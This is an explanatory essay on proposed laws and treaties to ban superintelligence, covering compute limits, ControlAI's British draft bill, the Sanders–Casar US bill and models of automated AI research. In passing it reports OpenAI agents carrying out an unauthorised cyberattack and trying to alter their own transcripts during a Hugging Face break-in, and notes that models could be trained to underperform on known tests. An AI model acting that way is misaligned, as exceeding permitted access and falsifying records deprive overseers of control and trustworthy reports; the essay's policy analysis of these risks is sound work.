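Scher and colleagues don't deny this and call their own plan a halt. They acknowledge that it would give up beneficial AI, cost industry and investors money, and surrender the American lead. They argue that bans are usually the wrong way to handle a dangerous technology, but that superintelligence is an exception because even a 10% chance of human extinction is a far higher risk than governments accept from nuclear power. They also argue that the halt is narrower than it sounds. Existing services would continue,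 factories would keep making AI chips, and developers could still build systems for particular jobs such as medical diagnosis, even above the limit if officials considered them safe. They considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would give other countries more time to react if one broke the agreement, but decided it was not clearly worth the cost.

Supporters of these plans argue that the halt must come now because waiting for clear warning signs means betting that the signs will appear before the danger does. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies concedes that governments might prefer smaller first steps that only keep a later shutdown possible, but it advises against them on the grounds that the situation probably won't become much clearer before it is too late.

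This reply will convince only people who already take the risk seriously, but it answers the charge of inconsistency. Someone who wants to prevent only superintelligence can still support a general halt if they believe that nobody will recognise the last safe model before someone trains the next one.

The halt might also last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems and experts agree that their methods work. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. During the halt, the effective cap could be lower than the headline figure, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors. Either government could block all general training above that level by refusing, and GPT-3, a 2020 model, took about thirty times that much compute.

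## Can a law ban superintelligence without naming a compute figure?

The draft treaties forbid training above a stated number of operations, which also rules out a good deal of ordinary AI. A law could instead target the skills and research that lead towards superintelligence, however much compute they take. ControlAI's draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel presented to the British Parliament on 8 September 2026, takes this approach and contains no compute figure. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress two weeks later also bans superintelligence without a compute figure, but it uses one to decide which other models to pause.

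MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published its text the day before Sobel presented the bill. The version before Parliament appears to follow ControlAI's 42-clause draft closely. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". It also describes the same controls on precursors, new criminal offences and duty to seek a worldwide ban. Smaller details, such as the size of the fines, may have changed.

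### What the British draft restricts

ControlAI's draft treats compute as a "precursor resource", which the government would monitor but not limit. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, such as companies that rent out AI chips. Each would have to record who its customers were, how much compute each one received and, as far as it knew, what for. Every supplier, large or small, would have to report any customer it suspected of using compute to break the law.

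The draft restricts four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. An AI counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", meaning that people give it no more than nominal help or carry out its instructions. Persuading someone to adopt a lawful political opinion doesn't count as manipulation. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers, including filtering the training data and not rewarding a model for these skills during training. Before doing so, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a particular risk and why the rules go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

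The draft bans automated AI research outright, calling it a "precursor accelerant". The ban covers work aimed at letting AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each major stage. The ban also covers AI systems that design AI chips under the same conditions.

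A person commits the main offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or to make its development easier, or by recklessly risking either result. Under the draft, any deliberate attempt to materially improve a listed skill counts as making development easier, and so does any automated AI research. Someone accused of the intentional offence can't argue that the work had a beneficial purpose, followed an industry code or was part of research on something else.

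Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion a year, the maximums would be £200 million and about £274,000 a day. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties. Ignoring the prescribed precautions would be a lesser offence, and ministers would set the fine, although the draft attaches that fine to the wrong subsection.

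### A company that trains a better flaw finder

Suppose a British company sells a model that finds flaws in its customers' software so that they can fix them, and its next model is markedly better. The draft lists breaking into systems as a precursor skill. Finding flaws is different, because a model that gives an engineer a list of them doesn't gain access to anything. But a model that finds flaws well can often exploit them once somebody connects it to ordinary software tools, so examiners would test for that. Suppose the old model broke into 10 of 100 test networks without human help, and the new one breaks into 40.

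Under the clause on precautions, an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill, and a jump from 10 to 40 surely qualifies. That definition applies only to that clause. The clauses on intent and recklessness use the same phrase without defining it, so a court would have to decide whether to apply the same test.

If the company trained the model to break into networks, perhaps to sell simulated attacks to banks that want to test their defences, it committed the intentional offence, even if nobody there wanted superintelligence. If it wanted only a model that was better at finding flaws, prosecutors would look at how it trained the model. Developers can confirm that a flaw is real by having the model write an attack that exploits it, and a company that rewarded successful attacks during training would struggle to deny that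 it was teaching the model to attack.

A company with no such aim may still have been reckless. Prosecutors would have to show that its work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, and that the company either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped. The draft makes the first part much easier to prove, because a court must presume a substantial risk once the work has led to a material improvement in a listed skill. It doesn't specify whether the company may rebut this presumption. Failing to follow a prescribed precaution is enough to prove the second part, if the failure contributed to the risk and the company has no evidence to the contrary.

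| What the company did | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Trained the model to break into networks, for defensive use | Intentional offence |
| Trained it only to find flaws, but skipped the prescribed data filtering | Reckless offence, unless the company has evidence to the contrary, and a breach of the precautions |
| Took every precaution, weighed the risk, and stopped when tests showed the jump | Probably no offence |
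| Took every precaution, but carried on training after seeing the test results | Possibly a reckless offence, repeated each day |

The company's staff could be liable too. An engineer who took part in the offence would have a defence only if they showed that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took every reasonable step to avoid it. Ministers would have to set up a scheme to encourage people to report accidents by reducing their fear of prosecution.

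Compute doesn't affect the result in any of these cases. A training run of 10^22 FLOP that made a model better at breaking into networks could be a crime, while one of 10^27 that left all four skills unchanged would be legal. The second case is unlikely in practice because a general model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking, a kind of carryover the draft requires precautions against. Most new general models would therefore trigger the presumption of substantial risk. Whether their developers could lawfully continue would depend largely on the precautions, which no minister has yet written.

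### The American bill and its 10^25 figure

The American bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The ban would be permanent, and Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* notes that reversing it would take another act of Congress. ControlAI's draft also sets no conditions for lifting its ban. Both are stricter in this respect than the 2025 Statement.

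The bill names a compute figure only for its temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that figure and DeepSeek-R1 below it. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one not already in use. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault, which even MIRI's draft treaty allows within a limit.

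The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so a president who opposed the law would only prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

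The bill also lists precursors to superintelligence, with no stated connection to the 10^25 figure. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A Chinese-language report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, also lists evading shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks.

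On a literal reading, some of these characteristics already exist. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July, and any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie. According to the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so an existing model might remain legal if its developer could remove them. Training a model to refuse a request is much easier than removing its ability to carry it out, and the department would have to decide whether refusal was enough.

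If the flaw finder took 10^25 operations or more to train, the American pause would forbid the run whatever the model could do. Below that figure, the company would mainly have to worry about whether its model could carry out unauthorised attacks. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and other employees a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty" for the company, meaning forced dissolution and the loss of its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Under the British draft, individuals could face longer sentences, but a convicted company could pay its fine and stay in business.

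### Laws that begin well before superintelligence

Neither bill is limited to superintelligence, because a law that banned only the finished system would not be broken until enforcing it had become dangerous. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If that is right, police can't simply switch the system off and arrest its makers, so the law has to stop the work earlier. Without a compute limit, it needs other signs of danger. ControlAI's draft uses precursor skills, which it defines as skills whose improvement people can reasonably regard as a sign that superintelligence is near.

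Sanders and Casar also have a broader aim. Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced" if their leaders admit to losing control of them. His office says the pause would hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their earlier promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. Both arguments support pausing ordinary frontier models, whether or not superintelligence is close.

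Critics object mainly to the word "precursor". Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post about the American bill, argues that the category is much vaguer than superintelligence and could cover ordinary engineering. Even a program that automatically searches for the best training settings is, in a weak sense, an AI system improving itself. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

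ControlAI's draft partly answers Ganglani. Under it, an engineer who chooses the settings to test and approves the search beforehand hasn't given the program material autonomy. The answer is weaker for an AI agent that runs overnight, writing code, testing it and changing its own plan, because nobody can easily tell when one "material stage" ends and the next begins. An engineer who guesses wrong could face life in prison, so careful people would avoid much lawful research that is close to what the draft bans.

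MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP also forbids plenty of harmless work, but a developer at least knows whether a training run is legal before starting it. Under ControlAI's draft, the most important evidence is improvement in a listed skill, which may appear only after training.

### Where the bills stand

On the day Sobel presented the private member's bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government would not support it but was considering narrower measures against national security risks.

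The American bill remains in committee in both chambers, with S. 5493 in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and H.R. 10538 in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

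### Making such a law work between rivals

A national law can't stop a company in another country. ControlAI's draft applies if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in Britain. A company that designed a model in London and trained it in Texas could be liable, but one that moved the whole project abroad would not be. Both bills would make their governments seek an international ban. The British draft requires at least one ministerial meeting on this every six months, and Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. The American sponsors would also use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

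An international version would need a substitute for proof of intent. British prosecutors can seize a company's emails, question its engineers and protect whistle-blowers. The United States and China would not give each other's investigators that access to their leading AI laboratories, and each could describe the same project as defensive.

A government would also find it hard to show that a rival's model had improved materially. Under the British draft, inspectors could test a company's system without the company watching, and could keep the tests secret. Secrecy is useful because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them. But few governments would let a rival's experts run secret tests on their most advanced model. Governments would first need to agree on a common set of tests, an older model to compare against, how large a gain counts as material, and a test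 site where neither side could steal the model or learn the other's methods of attack.

Armies and intelligence agencies also value the listed skills. ControlAI's draft binds the British state as well as companies, so Britain's intelligence agencies could not develop an AI that hacks on its own. A government that accepted the same rule in a treaty would give up a useful weapon without an easy way to check that its rival had done the same.

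Rival governments can check chips and electricity more easily than intentions, so a treaty on this model would probably need a compute figure. It could combine Scher and colleagues' presumption about unauthorised runs above the limit with skill tests for smaller models. The British registers of compute customers would be a useful start, but they depend on what suppliers report, so each government would want inspectors to compare the other's registers with the chips in its data centres.

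## Could AI systems under the limit build superintelligence themselves?

Critics think a compute limit could fail even if inspectors counted every AI chip in the world and no training run ever crossed the limit, because companies could still use their permitted models to do AI research. Models below the limit can already do some AI research, and thousands of copies working without breaks might improve algorithms faster than people could. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so the amount needed for superintelligence could eventually fall below the limit. A company could then train superintelligence legally.

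In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better ones, which then improve AI faster. Few dispute that better algorithms reduce the compute requirement, since it has fallen several-fold a year while people did most of the research. It is much less certain how much of the research AI can take over, whether progress would then speed up or fade, and how far the requirement can fall.

### The feedback loop in numbers

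Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation. The 22 authors of this September paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2025 Statement, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their equation, A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, and E is research effort:

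rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a research team of constant size will improve the software by a smaller percentage each year.

Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in step with A, because a company that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher can run twice as many on the same chips. The equation then becomes

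growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the quality, so the company can run more than twice as many AI researchers in the next round. If r is below 1, each round achieves less than the one before, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

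Historical estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. With those averages, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first four taking 4.5, 5.5, 6.8 and 8.4 months.

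The same equation shows how long a safety margin would last if the compute needed for superintelligence fell as fast as software quality rose:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold fall | Time for a millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 11 years | 102 years |
| 1 | The same length | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 18 months | 19 months |

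If r is 1 or below, a wider margin adds years. If r stayed at 1.4, widening the margin from a thousandfold to a millionfold would add only about five weeks. That row is not a realistic forecast, because the equation implies infinite progress after 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, that chips have a maximum speed, and that r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, though nobody knows how close those limits are.

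The evidence that r is above 1 is also thin. It comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% ranges were about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. They measured research effort crudely, by counting people who had published papers. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs. If so, r would be lower under a compute limit. But most estimates leave out post-training, and including it would make r higher.

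The research group Forethought published two papers on this loop in 2025. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", a burst of progress from better software alone. Davidson and Houlden then modelled its speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Besides r, their model depends on how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, how much researchers gain from working in parallel, and how far today's software is from the best possible.

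How well a compute limit works depends heavily on how much software can still improve. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, and that the best possible software is ten thousand times more efficient than today's. Automated research could then lower the requirement to 10^26 FLOP, but no further. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold however fast software improved, while a limit of 10^27 FLOP would fail. A strict limit therefore gives some protection against automated research, but only if software stops improving before the requirement falls to the limit.

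All of this assumes that AI does every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that let AI researchers run on less compute from gains that let them do new tasks. In its model, research capacity ultimately grows only as fast as the slower of two processes: the growth of effective compute and the shrinking of the set of tasks that only people can do. If a company could run its AI researchers on a hundredth of the compute, but its staff still had to choose which experiments to run, they would soon have far more results than they could act on.

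### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Expert-level AI models could easily supply a large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. Once models reach expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. A limit on training compute wouldn't reduce that number, because the chips would be running models that had already been trained.

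But AI researchers would also have to test their ideas, and most tests are training runs on the same scarce chips. Whitfill and Wu model this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their answer depends on σ, a measure of how easily thinking can replace experiments. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips for experiments limits research effort, and adding AI researchers only brings a company closer to that limit. An intelligence explosion is then possible only if ideas become so much easier to find as the field advances that human researchers alone could have set one off. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more and better thinking, and an explosion is possible.

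The data do not settle which case is right. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an explosion can't happen if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may not reveal much about what works in a large model, though researchers have made successful predictions from very small ones. Better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs. But Chan and colleagues point out that the same algorithms make training more efficient in the same proportion, so an experiment that has to keep up with the largest models needs as much compute as before.

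A compute limit would change this debate because the largest legal training run would stop growing. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100 chips 90 days, so a company with 100,000 H100s could do about 300 such runs at once. Its AI researchers wouldn't have to guess from small experiments what works at full size. A strict limit that let companies keep their chips could therefore make the shortage of compute for experiments less severe than it is today.

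A limit may also slow automated research. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms raise a model's ability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that example, if governments froze training compute, ability would rise for a while and then stop, no matter how many AI researchers kept looking for improvements. But the paper adds that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. Under a limit, companies would pay for algorithms that work within it. I would not expect ability to stay flat for long, but there is no direct evidence either way.

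### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

The most striking figures come from AI companies, which have the best data but also an interest in looking advanced. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who give 1% for March, describe "led" research as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

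However, even when AI does a large share of the work, the remaining work limits how much faster research goes. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the team works only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

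Anthropic's estimate of its overall speedup is much smaller. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, made them about four times as productive. The company explained the gap by estimating that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed.

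Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that conversion. Redwood, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, guesses that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and thinks a fortyfold speedup would do much more than double it. If Redwood is right and the staff's estimate is accurate, Anthropic's progress should already have been close to doubling. More likely, the staff overestimated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assessed an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which cites evidence that people find such surveys hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI does all of it.

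OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, regardless of the quality of the work. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. OpenAI relied on an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and warned that research overall probably wouldn't speed up in proportion to these numbers.

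Tests show the same mix of fast improvement and missing skills. On a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce research results, the success rate was about 20% in 2024 and nearly perfect fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated research pipeline has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They add that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work faster, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

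A later result points in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 17 November 2026 in which the institute tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's work is research and writing about AI, so the result is weaker evidence about writing and testing code, where agents are strongest.

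### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these figures to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of ability × points of ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if one more point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would have sustained itself at Anthropic if switching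 models had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The gain so far seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, each point was worth

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

a gain of 9%. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

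Their calculation averages over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably growing. They believe the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The share of OpenAI's research compute spent running coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, which suggests that the agents have become far more useful. The most recent points may therefore be worth more than 9%, but the companies haven't published the figures that would show how much. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are approaching the threshold.

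The acceleration might also be narrow. AI agents are good at optimising anything a computer can check quickly, such as how fast a program trains a model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this optimisation could produce ever more efficient code without making AI much better at messier work in law, management or biology. That would fall short of superintelligence. They also warn that a narrow system might broaden the progress by discovering a general method, such as one that lets a model learn from very few examples.

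The evidence partly supports the objection. Permitted systems already do a good deal of AI research, and their share is growing quickly. Nobody has shown that they can do the whole research process on their own, and the companies' own figures suggest that they couldn't in the summer of 2026. But they may be able to within a few years, so their current limits offer little reassurance for a treaty meant to last decades.

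### A limit low enough to exclude AI researchers

Governments could set the limit so low that no permitted model would make a useful AI researcher. Inspectors would enforce it by tracking chips, as with any limit on training. Such a limit may already be too late, because models already write most of Anthropic's code, and MIRI's draft lets companies keep using existing models. Governments would have to forbid companies to use those models for AI research. Enforcing that ban would require monitoring inference, the more intrusive control that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid by acting early.

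MIRI's limit would also stop excluding models as capable as today's best research models after about three years, if those models took 10^27 FLOP to train and the compute needed to match them kept falling tenfold a year. A limit this low would also forbid next year's general models, so adopting it would break the promise to leave near-future AI alone no less than a pause would.

### MIRI's restrictions on research

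Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion about compute limits, so Article VIII of their draft agreement restricts research itself. Countries would ban work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as training methods that need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative while better algorithms can substitute for more compute.

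They give three reasons. First, even if the compute requirement fell threefold each year, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress, and a similar jump could leave inspectors with almost no warning. Third, researchers might find an alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's models, that needs so little compute that a limit on FLOP would be nearly irrelevant.

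Scher and colleagues want the ban to be narrow, with explicit exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars, though they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI. Inspectors would verify it mainly by monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. The draft's list of approved training methods would also help, because an unfamiliar algorithm in a company's code would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments have experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields need special materials that inspectors can look for, whereas AI research needs chips, which almost every other computing business also uses.

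Automated research would weaken verification by interview. An interview programme can cover ten thousand scientists, but it can't cover the agents that a few of them run in secret. If the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered could together produce 10,000 tokens a second, they would do the work of about 1,700 researchers by Chan and colleagues' conversion. That assumes the model is as good as a human expert, which no current model is. These AI researchers would also have to run their experiments on the same 16 chips, so how much they could discover depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

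Inspectors could examine what the agents do in registered data centres. OpenAI has sorted its own coding agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to study to reporting the results, so this is possible for someone with access to the records. Inspectors from a rival country would need the same access and a way to tell that the company hadn't altered the records. Even an honest company might hand over false records if its agents had altered them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face break-in.

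A ban on research would let people keep every product they use today, but it would stop most of the work that improves those products. ControlAI's British draft would leave more room for ordinary development because it allows automated research if a person approves each major stage. However, inspectors would struggle to tell whether an engineer had considered each plan or just clicked "yes".

### A budget for experiments

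Governments could limit the total compute each developer uses for experiments, as well as the size of each run. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. A rule that limits only the size of each run misses most of this compute. In MIRI's draft, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. A run of about that size takes three H100s roughly 90 days, so without the draft's research ban, a company with 100,000 of these chips could do about 30,000 such runs every three months.

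A budget would have to cover every model a company works on. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Computing hardware assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but an increase in hardware assigned to other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute moves to other uses when new controls block one. Those other uses may include the experiments that a treaty is meant to slow.

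Verifying the total compute used for experiments would be easier than judging the purpose of each one. Inspectors could allow each developer a certain number of chips for training and check that the rest only run finished models. Slow cables between chips would prevent a large training run, but not an experiment that fits on three chips. Inspectors would have to rerun samples of the declared work, as MIRI's draft proposes, often enough to catch many small runs hidden among ordinary customer traffic.

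The budget is most effective if experiments are indispensable, but in that case a software explosion was already unlikely. If AI researchers can replace experiments with thinking, an explosion is a serious danger and the budget does little to stop it. The budget is most useful between these extremes, where fewer experiments would slow the loop and give governments more time. It would also do the least damage to near-future AI. Companies could still release better models, though less often, and customers would probably not notice at first.

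Chan and colleagues don't propose a compute limit, but some of their suggestions would make any of these remedies more practical. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, which would help show whether experiments are a bottleneck. They also suggest limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and plans for pausing particular research in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

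Reporting requirements would not restrict next year's models, and governments could introduce them now. They could add a compute budget for experiments if the reports showed the feedback loop strengthening, and keep a ban on research in reserve. But governments have to agree on the ban and train inspectors before they need them. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that software would be improving ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation, which is less time than most arms control treaties have taken to negotiate.

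## Can human-level AI be permitted while superintelligence is banned?

If inspectors could stop companies from using AI systems to improve AI, governments might allow human-level AI and ban only more capable systems. But this works only if human-level AI stays human-level in use. It might not, because a company can copy a model a million times and run it on faster chips, which it can't do with an employee.

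### Faster, more numerous or better

Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance across many general fields "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", a category that presumably includes today's companies and universities. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can prove theorems that no number of chimpanzees could prove, however long they had.

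Making workers faster usually helps more than adding workers, because a group has to divide the job and spend time communicating. *Superintelligence 5*, an online study guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. People in a group may have different knowledge and approaches, but the guide doesn't count this as a general advantage of numbers, because a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

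Only quality superintelligence requires a better model. A developer with a permitted human-level model can pursue the other two forms, speed and collective superintelligence, by buying chips. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a large or fast enough workforce could do the research needed to build a better mind.

### A million copies for one day

Imagine a lawful model that is as good as a competent professional at every kind of office work. Its developer runs a million copies day and night, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, then each day the copies do

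24 hours × 50 ÷ 2,000 hours = 0.6 person-years per copy,

0.6 × 1,000,000 copies = 600,000 person-years in total.

A company with 10,000 employees would need 60 years to do as much.

These numbers are high but not absurd. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 6% of its chips to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, though those copies are already superintelligent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he compares them to a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

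The thought experiment amounts to 150 million people working eight-hour days. That is near the top of Chan and colleagues' range for OpenAI's chips, and their central figure of 20 million would give 80,000 person-years of work a day. The thought experiment also assumes that the copies can do every kind of work, which is doubtful. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the company already had the chips for millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

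Whether the million copies together would be superintelligent, although no single copy is, depends on the standard used. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to finish in about a year. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 person-years, which the million copies would match in 20 hours. Some problems can't be divided among copies because each step depends on the last. But a chain of reasoning that took one expert all ten years would take one copy about 17 days, still far less than the one-year limit.

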